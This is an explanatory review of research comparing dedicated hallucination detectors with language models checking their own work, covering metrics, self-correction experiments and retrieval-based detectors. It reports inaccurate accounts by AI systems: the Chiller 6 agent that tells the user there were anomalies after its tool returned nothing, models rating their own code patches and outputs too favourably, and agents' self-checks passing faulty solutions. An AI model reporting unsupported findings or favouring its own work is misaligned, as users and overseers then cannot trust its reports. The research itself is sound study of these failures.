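# Dedicated hallucination detectors compared with a model's checks of its own work

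## What is being compared, and how accuracy is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text piece by piece, and it writes false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers call its false or unsupported statements hallucinations. In a chatbot's answer, a hallucination is a wrong sentence that the reader may not notice. But many models now work as agents, which plan a task, call tools such as a search engine or a command line, and use the results to choose the next step, sometimes dozens of times in a row. A hallucination at one step can therefore affect the steps that follow.

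Three kinds of checker might catch the error: the model that made it (the generator), another general-purpose model, or a detector built for the job. Many studies report how well one or another of these performs, but their results are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what counts as an error, give their checkers different information and report different measures.

### An agent run that goes wrong

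*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short example from an industrial maintenance system. The user asked whether the condenser water flow of a cooling machine, Chiller 6, showed any anomalies in one week of April 2020. The system downloaded the machine's sensor history, then listed the file's contents and confirmed that the flow sensor was there. Next, it ran an anomaly-detection tool on that sensor, and the tool returned an empty string, with no result and no error message. In the fourth and last step, the system told the user that there were anomalies.

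An agent run, or trajectory, is an ordered record of steps. Each step has a thought (the model's stated reasoning), an action (usually a tool call) and an observation (what the tool returned). The final answer looks normal on its own, and a reader can spot the fault only by comparing it with the empty observation one step earlier.

### What counts as a hallucination

Suppose Chiller 6 really did have anomalies that week. The run gives no way to tell. Was the answer still a hallucination?

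Badave and colleagues count a thought or action as a hallucination if it does not fit the observations from earlier steps, the task's specification or the role of the agent that produced it. The claim here meets that definition because nothing supported it. It would not be a hallucination under the definition in *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which calls a run hallucinated when its plausible final answer differs from the known correct one, so a lucky guess that turns out correct does not count.

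The two approaches also differ in the other direction. If an agent copies a false date from a web page, its final answer is wrong, so it fails the AgentHallu test. But *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) would not call this a hallucination, because the agent was faithful to what it read. It limits the word to actions that are unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its past steps or its current observations. Hallucinated actions are therefore a subset of wrong ones. Clicking a button that does not exist is a hallucination, while ending up on the wrong page may just be a mistake. The loosest definition, from the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), covers almost any error an agent can make. It includes "fictitious or erroneous operations" in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication.

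Some researchers avoid the labelling problem by making the errors themselves. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, took real agent runs and had LLMs insert invented premises, bad tool arguments or misread tool results. They know exactly what changed and where, and they avoid waiting for natural errors, which are infrequent and expensive to label. The price is that an inserted error may differ from one a model would make unprompted. (They do report that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with scores on natural hallucinations.)

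These choices directly affect the accuracy figures. A detector that compares each claim with the earlier observations should flag the Chiller 6 answer. If the anomalies were real, an AgentHallu-style scorer would count that flag as a false alarm.

### Five kinds of check

| Check | What it has to go on |
|---|---|
| The generator, in the same conversation | The request, its own earlier output and every tool result still in its context |
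| The generator, in a fresh conversation | Whatever someone pastes in: the output alone, or the output with the request or the run |
| Another general-purpose model | The same kind of pasted material, plus knowledge from different training |
| A dedicated detector | Whatever its builders chose: one step, the whole run, outside documents or the generator's internal activations |
| Execution, such as a test suite | The behaviour of the finished product when a computer runs it |

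The first two rows use the same model, with the same gaps in knowledge, but the surrounding text differs, and that can matter a good deal. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate code patches either in a new conversation, where the patch arrived as part of the user's message, or in the conversation where the model had just written it. Models rated the same patch as more correct and less risky in the second case. This happened because the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation, and the effect was strongest when the model really had written it. Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. A self-check tested on other models' outputs will therefore often look better than it is in use.

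However, a fresh conversation does not always help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors, and found no significant difference between reviews in the original session and in a new one. That comparison is hard to interpret because the new-session reviewer did not get the original request, so two things changed at once, and because the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw model output. Khullar and colleagues' result deserves more weight, although their tasks were simple and they did not test long agent runs.

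A reviewer that is a different model from the generator has different knowledge, which can make its checks better or worse. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models also reviewed Claude's work. They raised 1,995 false alarms, 187 of which were attributed, by keyword search, to gaps in the reviewer's training. In 136 cases, the reviewer said that a feature or tool associated with the generator did not exist.

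Dedicated detectors are the most varied group. Badave and colleagues trained three. The first receives a single step at a time, the second receives the current step along with the earlier ones and estimates whether it follows from them, and the third receives the entire run. In the Chiller 6 example, the single-step detector is at a disadvantage because the empty tool result is in step three and the false claim is in step four, so it never receives both together. Qiu and colleagues divide detectors by whether they use outside evidence. Reference-based detectors compare an output with evidence such as search results. Reference-free detectors rely on signals from the model itself, such as whether it gives the same answer when asked several times, or patterns in its internal activations, which don't appear in the transcript.

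For code, execution is often the gold standard, within the limits of what the tests cover, but the Chiller 6 question has no test suite. It is also easy to confuse an independent execution check with an agent running its own tests. An agent that runs its own tests decides what to test and how to read the output, so it is still doing a self-check, even though it uses tools. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the two. They recorded what an agent's own checks showed about its first complete solution, rebuilt that solution in a clean environment and ran the benchmark's official evaluator on it.

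### Detecting, locating and repairing

One of Luo and colleagues' runs shows the three tasks in sequence. The model GLM-5.2 had to finish a proof that addition is commutative in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs. It wrote a complete proof and compiled it. The compiler rejected the proof (detection) and reported an error at line 13 (location). The model rewrote that part of the proof, and the new version compiled (repair).

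Without a compiler, a model's scores for detecting, locating and correcting errors can differ widely. Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 English factual passages, half of them with inserted errors. It scored 71.3% on whether a passage contained an error, but only 42.9% on marking the altered words. It correctly fixed 63.8% of the errors it had located. That last figure is so high only because it excludes every error the model failed to find. Repair rates are often calculated this way, so comparing one with a detection rate requires checking the denominator.

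Careful annotators could also disagree about where a fault occurred, because there is more than one way to define its location. Badave and colleagues place the Chiller 6 fault in step four, where the system made up a finding. Liu and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. By that definition, the fault is arguably in step three, where retrying the tool might have produced a result.

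### The measures, on one table

Luo and colleagues tested ten agents, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. (All ten are older than the strongest models of December 2026.) On average the agents' first complete solution was correct 31.9% of the time. The agents' own checks passed 90.3% of the correct solutions and caught 61.4% of the faulty ones. Scaled up to 1,000 solutions, and ignoring the few checks that gave no usable result, that comes to:

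| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 418 | 31 | 449 |
| Passed | 263 | 288 | 551 |
| Total | 681 | 319 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of faulty items that the check flags: 418 of 681, or 61%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are faulty: 418 of 449, or 93%. So when these agents found a problem there nearly always was one, but they missed almost four faulty solutions in ten. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

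$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.74$$

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (418 + 288) / 1,000, or 70.6%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits detectors that give a score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half, so guessing yields 0.5. When a detector gives only two verdicts, as in the table, AUROC equals the average of recall and the share of sound items passed, here about 0.76. Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for GPT-5 rating its own code patches in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a later turn of the same conversation and 0.89 in the same turn. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. It also does not show where to set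 the cutoff, and a detector that ranks items well can still miss most errors if the cutoff is too high.

What a user usually wants to know is something else: if the check passed this item, how likely is it to be sound? Bayes' rule gives the answer. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of items that are faulty before any check), *r* for recall and *s* for the share of sound items that pass:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{s(1-b)}{s(1-b) + (1-r)b}$$

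With the figures above, this is 0.288 / (0.288 + 0.263), or about 52%. Luo and colleagues report 51.5% because they average the ratio over the ten agents. A pass from the agent's own check therefore raised the chance of a correct solution from 32% to only about 52%.

Most of that is due to the base rate. If only 5% of solutions had been faulty, with the same *r* and *s*, about 98% of passed solutions would have been sound. Precision would have fallen from 93% to 25%, because there would have been many more sound solutions to flag by mistake. In practice, *r* and *s* change too. GPT-5.5 got 49% of its first solutions right and Qwen3.5-9B got 12%, but GPT-5.5's checks caught only 50% of its own faulty solutions, while Qwen3.5-9B's caught 70%. Perhaps a strong model's remaining errors are harder to find.

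### Why a useless detector can have a high F1

An alarm that flags every solution would have 100% recall, 68.1% precision (the base rate), and an F1 of 0.81. That is higher than the 0.74 F1 of the agents' checks, even though the alarm provides no information.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that this is a general property of the measure. If a detector cannot tell items apart and flags *c* out of *n*, its expected F1 is 2*cb* / (*bn* + *c*). That expression rises with *c*, so the best policy is to flag everything, which yields

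$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.10 when 5% of examples contain hallucinations, 0.67 when 50% do, and 0.95 when 90% do. F1 can therefore mislead at high base rates, which agent datasets tend to have. In the dataset from Badave and colleagues, human reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of runs, so flagging every run gets an F1 of 0.812. Their three trained detectors scored only 0.53 to 0.59, but the detectors' AUROC of 0.60 to 0.69 shows that they had learned a little.

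Accuracy has a milder version of the same problem. A check that flagged every solution as faulty would be right on 68.1% of the 1,000 solutions above, close to the 70.6% of the real checks. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by testing on sets that are half faulty and half sound, where giving the same verdict every time scores 50%. They also give half credit for an answer of "uncertain", so a model that always gives that answer scores 50% too. Their best result on agent runs, 72.4% for GPT-5.4 in English, is a clearer sign of skill than a similar accuracy on an unbalanced dataset would be.

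Two scores labelled F1 may not measure the same quantity. The formula above treats "faulty" as the class to find; with the classes swapped, the table gives 0.66 instead of 0.74. Liu and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Because 443 of their 693 runs are hallucinated, flagging every run would score 0.78 on ordinary F1 but only 0.39 on macro-F1. Song counts individual planted errors instead of whole runs, and treats a reviewer's finding of a genuine defect that nobody planted as a false alarm. Song's F1 scores of 27.1% for the same-session review and 28.6% for the fresh one therefore cannot be compared with the 81% for an alarm that flags every run.

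## Controlled experiments on models correcting themselves without outside help

In the simplest self-check, the generator answers a question, is asked to review its answer, and then keeps or changes it, without tools, a test suite or a second model. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction because the model gets no new information between the two attempts. Most experiments on it also avoid the trouble with F1, since they measure how many answers are right before and after the check.

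### The 2023 result

In 2023 several research groups reported that models did much better on reasoning tasks when they criticised and revised their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that these gains depended on a detail of how the experiments were set up.

Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer when given a prompt such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answered again using its own feedback. It could review and revise up to twice. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 school maths word problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts, which the models answered from memory). GPT-3.5 answered all the questions, and GPT-4 answered a random 200 from each of the two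 larger sets.

Sometimes the review worked. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first removed a quarter of the guests and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, which gave $18. On review it noticed the double discount and gave the right answer, $24. Overall, though, accuracy fell or at best stayed the same:

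| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the answer key as a stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
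| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

The last column shows where the earlier gains came from. Two of the earlier studies compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as the model was right. Under that rule the model never reconsiders a right answer, so its changes can raise its accuracy but not lower it.

The rule would raise scores even if the models guessed at random. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a model that guessed among the options it had not yet tried would correct a wrong answer within two rounds half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it actually reached, and GPT-4 from 82% to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached by reviewing its work. The improvement on this test is therefore almost no evidence that the models can find their own mistakes.

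Without the answer key, the models were poor at judging when to change an answer. GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its GSM8K answers, and it changed more of the others from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On CommonSenseQA, it replaced at least half of its right answers with wrong ones in the first round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which are usually related to the question's topic, and to a prompt that makes the model more likely to pick another option.

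Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in an earlier test that asked models to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. Only the feedback step made clear that the text had to include all of the words. When they put this requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

Self-correction also takes more computation, since one round requires three calls to the model. The obvious alternative is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times from scratch and the most common answer is used. With an earlier version of GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% for a single answer to 82.5% with three answers and 88.2% with nine. Debate between copies of the model reached only 83.0% with nine responses.

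These models are now three years old and far weaker than those of December 2026, so the numbers are out of date. The flaws in the earlier studies still matter because a new claim about self-correction can have the same flaws.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model might fail to correct itself because it can't find the error, or because it finds the error but can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. For four of the puzzles, at least three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, which is about matching brackets, a program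 did most of the marking. The errors were not subtle. In the fourth step of one solution, PaLM 2 dropped one of the four words it was sorting.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step in each solution or state that there was none. GPT-4 scored highest, at 52.9%, but it was acting as a general-purpose judge because PaLM 2 had written the solutions. Only PaLM 2 Unicorn was checking its own work, and its best overall score was 24.7%. That figure is an uncertain measure of self-checking because the researchers had chosen which solutions to include partly by whether PaLM 2's final answer was right.

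Tyen and colleagues also tested whether a model could detect that something was wrong without locating the error. They used an average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Since 85% of the final answers were wrong, calling every answer wrong would score 78. PaLM 2 beat that in only one of 15 attempts (five puzzles with three ways of prompting).

Models also raised more false alarms on sound solutions when they judged each step separately instead of the whole solution at once, probably because each extra judgement is another chance to see an error that isn't there.

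For the repair test, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of the first wrong step. The model kept everything before that step, rewrote the step until it got a different version (with at most eight tries) and then finished the solution. It repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, and spoiled at most 11% of the right ones. It repaired only 5% to 22% when it rewrote a step at a random location instead, so knowing the location does help. The phrase "can correct them" in the title is generous, because even with the location, PaLM 2 left more than half of its wrong answers wrong on every puzzle.

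The same experiment included an early dedicated detector. Tyen and colleagues trained PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model, on the labelled errors from four puzzles and tested it on the fifth. It located errors better than PaLM 2 Unicorn on four of the five. This comparison flatters the detector, though, because it uses Unicorn's results from the prompt that asked about the whole solution at once. Unicorn did much better on two puzzles when it checked step by step:

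| Puzzle | Small trained detector | Unicorn, whole solution at once | Unicorn, best of three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 37.7% | 18.0% | 55.7% |
| Logical deduction | 6.0% | 6.7% | 38.0% |
| Arithmetic | 26.0% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Matching brackets | 33.6% | 11.0% | 17.9% |

The detector wins three comparisons against the best prompt and loses two by a wide margin. Choosing the best prompt after the fact favours Unicorn, so the fair comparison lies between the two columns. In a simulation, the repairs began to outweigh the damage on most puzzles when the checker's accuracy reached roughly 60% to 70%, but neither checker was that accurate.

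### Right answers kept plus wrong answers repaired

Whether a round of self-correction helps depends on two probabilities and on how good the model was to begin with. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, set this out in a formula. The confidence level, *CL*, is the probability that a right answer is still right after the check. The critique score, *CS*, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. If *Acc*₀ is the accuracy of the first answers, then after one round

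$$Acc_1 = Acc_0 \cdot CL + (1 - Acc_0) \cdot CS$$

The first term counts the right answers that the model keeps and the second counts the wrong answers that it repairs.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and in one round it keeps 95% of its right answers and repairs 10% of its wrong ones. It keeps 760 right answers and gains 20, for a total of 780, so its accuracy falls by two percentage points. A weaker model with the same *CL* and *CS* that starts with 500 right answers improves, because it keeps 475 and repairs 50, for a total of 525.

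If *CL* and *CS* stay the same from round to round, the accuracy after *t* rounds is

$$Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t (Upp - Acc_0), \qquad Upp = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}, \qquad \alpha = CL - CS$$

In the example, *Upp* is 0.10 / 0.15, or 66.7%, and both models' accuracy moves towards it regardless of where it starts. Yang and colleagues call this value an upper bound, but that is true only for a model that starts below it. If a model starts above it, repeated checking lowers the model's accuracy towards that value.

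The formula also shows why intrinsic self-correction becomes harder to justify as models improve. A round raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{CS}{1 - CL} > \frac{Acc_0}{1 - Acc_0}$$

At 95% accuracy the right-hand side is 19, so a model that spoils 2% of its right answers must repair 38% of its wrong ones to break even. In Tyen and colleagues' experiment on the object-tracking puzzle, PaLM 2 repaired 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones when given the location of the error. They calculate that these rates would raise a model at 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one at 99% to 92.8%.

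For a single round, the formula is true by definition. The theory's substantive claim is that *CL* and *CS* stay constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues tested this with eight models (among them GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B) on eight datasets. They measured both values after one round and used them to predict the curve for five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results. This is a little surprising, because the wrong answers that survive several rounds should be the hard ones, which would make *CS* fall. They did not try demanding multi-step reasoning tasks, and their prompt simply asked the question again. With a more loaded prompt, the pattern can look different. Huang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA and then climbed to 41.8%, a reversal the formula can't produce as long as *CL* is larger than *CS*.

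### Neutral prompts and special training

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed failed self-correction on the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. They argued that telling a model to "find problems" implies that there are some. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 where you can find a snake in tall grass, and it correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it reasoned that snakes also live in other places and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when told to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one.

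GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered six sets of questions at zero temperature. With "find problems" prompts, average accuracy fell by 5.8 points for GPT-3.5, 8.6 for GPT-4 Turbo and 11.7 for Llama 3.1, but rose slightly for Mistral. With neutral prompts, all four models improved by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

These gains are statistically significant but tiny. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00%, or one more correct answer out of 1,221. For GPT-4 Turbo, the disagreement with Huang and colleagues is also smaller than the titles suggest. Huang and colleagues had also tried a fairly neutral prompt ("Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation"), and after two rounds of it GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was only half a point lower on each of two tests. But with the same prompt, also at zero temperature, Llama 2 fell from 62% to 41.5% on GSM8K and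 from 64% to 43% on CommonSenseQA. Neutral wording therefore seems to prevent the loss of accuracy in some models but not in others. Even where it does, using three calls to the model this way improves accuracy very little, whereas voting among three independent answers had gained GPT-3.5 almost six points on GSM8K.

Liu and colleagues reported much larger gains for some models in the Qwen 2.5 family. The 14-billion-parameter version's average score rose from 73.7% to 85.4%. But its first answers were oddly poor, scoring 74.5% on GSM8K, where the 3-billion-parameter version scored 85.2%. Something probably went wrong in the first attempt, perhaps with the format of the answers, and any second attempt might have fixed it.

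Temperature mattered for GPT-3.5 but hardly at all for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 usually gave its verdict before its justification, whereas GPT-4 Turbo reasoned first. A random error in the verdict does more harm when the justification comes after it.

Training can achieve more than prompting. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) taught a model to make good use of a second attempt through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the trained model's second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. Training raised the rate at which the model fixed wrong answers from 9.5% to 14.5%, and had a larger effect on the rate at which it turned right answers into wrong ones, which fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. In Yang and colleagues'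 terms, the training mostly raised *CL*.

### Errors planted in a model's own reasoning

In all of these experiments, the model finished its answer before anyone asked it to reconsider. Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, can correct themselves partway through that reasoning. Researchers test this by planting an error in a model's unfinished text and letting the model continue.

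In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens (short pieces of text) of a solution to a maths problem. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then altered something in the text, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The original model continued from the altered text as though it had written it. In one case the problem gave an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, and the altered text had 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B worked out the wrong rate, then went back to the 1.2 given in the problem and started the calculation again.

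| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | GSM8K, error planted in its own working | MATH-500, error planted in its own working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 54.0% |
| R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 90.0% |

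R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was hardly affected, while the three smallest models nearly always carried the error through to the end. Silver and colleagues rightly stress that even models without special training sometimes recover, but Llama 3.3 70B still failed on more than half of the GSM8K problems, although many of the planted errors contradicted the text of the question. A model's own errors are likely to be more plausible and harder to notice, so R1's 89% probably overstates how well it would catch its own mistakes.

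### The same error as the model's own and as the user's

A low recovery rate doesn't show whether the model could have spotted the error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, addressed this by showing each model the same error in two places. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the wrong answer is 3. If the wrong answer is part of the user's message, the model objects and gives 2. If it stands at the start of the model's own reply, the model may just end its turn there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

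$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

so a value of 1 means that the model never corrects an error in its own reply, even though it can correct that error elsewhere.

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. On errors inserted into GSM8K solutions, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 18% of the time when it was in their own. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a blind spot, correcting 99.7% of trivial errors like the one above when they were in the user's message and 42.7% when they were in its own reply.

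Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and a few were better at correcting "their own" errors than the user's. Qwen3-14B gives the clearest comparison because it can run with reasoning on or off. It recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning off and 84.3% with reasoning on. The model is the same in both cases, so it can't have lacked the knowledge. With reasoning off, adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the figure to 86.8%.

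Tsui traces the difference to training data. In the standard datasets for teaching models to answer questions, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two of the datasets made with reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, the blind spot shrank by 76%.

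One limit of this design is that nobody asks the model to check its work. The model has to respond to an error in the user's message, but it can simply stop after an error in its own reply. The blind spot therefore measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted, not how well it would review its work if asked. Unprompted correction matters a great deal in a long agent run, where nobody intervenes after each step.

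### Does the model lack the knowledge?

Asking a model again will not help if it made an error because it lacked the knowledge to avoid it, which is probably the right explanation for many natural errors. Tsui also took errors that three small models (Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then corrected only 4% to 11% of them, depending on the test. They certainly had the knowledge to fix those errors, but the rest could be due to missing knowledge or something else. These rates are far below the 88% for planted errors, which is a reason not to read the 64.5% as an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

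But missing knowledge can't explain all of the model's errors. When GPT-3.5 answered each GSM8K question nine times, the majority answer was right 88.2% of the time, against 76.7% for a single answer. So on at least one question in nine, the model found the right answer more often than not but could still get it wrong on a single attempt. A competent reviewer should catch such slips, yet GPT-3.5's accuracy fell slightly when it reviewed its own answers.

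Having the right answer doesn't guarantee that a model will find the error either. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first mistake in students' solutions, even when given a correct solution. This did not test self-checking, because the solutions were not the models' own, but it does suggest that comparing a line of reasoning with a correct one is a separate skill.

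### Does the earlier conversation get in the way?

A model that reviews its work in the same conversation can still see the earlier reasoning that supports its answer. The best evidence that this matters comes from experiments that change where a text appears but keep its content fixed. Tsui did this with planted errors. Khullar and colleagues did it with code patches, and they did ask the models for a judgement. The models rated the patches as more correct in the conversation where they had written them.

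Tsui also looked for a mechanism inside two small models. He compared their internal activations when an error was in the user's message with those when it was in the model's own reply, and took the average difference. He then subtracted this difference while the model was reading an error in its own reply, which made the error look more like the user's. This raised the share of GSM8K errors that Llama 3.1 8B corrected in its own replies from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. But the model corrected 65.2% of errors when they were in the user's message, so the adjustment closed less than half of the gap. Adding "Wait" worked through a nearly separate mechanism. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), earlier work on self-correction never formally answered why writing something makes a model worse at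 seeing what is wrong with it.

If the conversation is the problem, a fresh one should help. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tried this with *DeepPresenter*, a system that makes slide presentations. They used Gemini 3 Pro to produce example runs for training a smaller model. In some runs, Gemini checked its own slides as it went along. In others, a second copy of Gemini checked them in a separate context and passed on its criticism. In both setups, the checker could look at images of the finished slides, so this was not strictly intrinsic self-correction.

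The researchers ran an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributes. They trained the small model on 300 self-checked runs and, for comparison, on 300 runs checked by a separate critic. The model scored 3.82 out of 5 before training, 3.94 after training on the self-checked runs, and 4.02 after training on the separately checked ones. The separate critic also flagged more defects, for instance 308 layout problems compared with 212 for self-checking.

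Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model tends to excuse its own defects when it checks them in the run that produced them. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The separate critic had its own detailed instructions for reviewers, so the context was not the only thing that changed. They also don't report how many of the additional flags were correct, and a critic that was just stricter would flag more too. The ablation measures the critic's value for making training data, and the finished system has no separate critic, partly because the agent did not always follow its advice.

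Song's comparison of old and new sessions points the other way, although it had the opposite flaw of giving the new session less information. On balance, the conversation seems to influence self-checks, most clearly in models without reasoning training. It is still unclear how much a fresh context helps a strong model with a long piece of work.

### Do models favour their own work?

A fresh context removes the earlier conversation, but the reviewer is still the model that did the work, so a bias will remain if models prefer their own output. Epoch AI gave six strong, recent models tasks from its own research and found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans ("How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", November 2026).

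This could happen even if a model doesn't recognise its own work. A model that favours a certain kind of analysis will tend to produce that kind and will also rate it highly, whoever wrote it. The problem would then be closer to missing knowledge than to favouritism, and another model with similar training might have the same bias. Khullar and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Telling a model that it had written the work hardly changed its ratings, but whether it had actually written the work did have some effect.

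Tsui's experiment can't determine whether it matters who wrote a text, because the models did not write the planted errors. He therefore limits his claims to a text's role in the conversation.

Other results don't look like models favouring their own work. GPT-3.5, which gave up half of its right answers on CommonSenseQA, was if anything too ready to abandon its own work. Silver and colleagues also repeated their test with errors planted in working that a different model had begun. QwQ 32B Preview solved 66.4% of the GSM8K problems when the working was its own, but only 24.0% when it came from the other model. It seems to have needed its own style of writing to start checking for mistakes. For most of the other models, the source of the working made little difference.

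## Dedicated detectors tested on single answers and single tool calls

GPT-3.5's repeated answers to the same maths problem contained information about its errors that asking it to review its work did not bring out. Some dedicated detectors try to extract that information without asking the model anything, while others only compare the model's answer with a document.

Detectors for single answers fall into three families. Document-based detectors check each claim against a source text. Sampling methods collect several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. Probes are small classifiers that take the generator's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, as their input. Sampling methods and probes blur the line between a detector and a self-check, because all their evidence comes from the generator. What makes them detectors is that nobody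 asks the generator for its opinion, and a separate procedure turns the evidence into a verdict. (Verifiers, which judge whole agent runs, are a separate development.)

### Comparing each claim with a document

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they answer from documents that a search system has retrieved. In this setting, a claim counts as a hallucination if the documents don't support it. A typical detector splits the answer into sentences, estimates the probability that the documents support each one, and flags the answer if any sentence's probability falls below a cutoff.

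*RAGTruth*, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), found the largest early gap between a dedicated detector and a general-purpose model. Annotators marked the unsupported words in nearly 18,000 answers by six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. The researchers trained Llama 2 13B on some of these answers and tested it on the rest. The trained model reached an F1 of 78.7%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt. GPT-4 Turbo found 98% of the faulty answers, but fewer than half of the answers it flagged were faulty.

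Two other detectors from 2024 were only about as accurate as GPT-4 or GPT-4o. MiniCheck, by Tang, Laban and Durrett, is a classifier with 770 million parameters, trained largely on synthetic data. GPT-4 wrote documents in which a claim follows only from two sentences together, and deleting one of those sentences made the claim unsupported. On a collection of existing datasets, MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a check's accuracy on faulty items and its accuracy on sound ones. MiniCheck cost about 400 times less to run. Lynx, by Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, is a version of Llama 3 70B that reads the question, document and answer, then writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict of pass or fail. On 15,000 examples, it was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4o.

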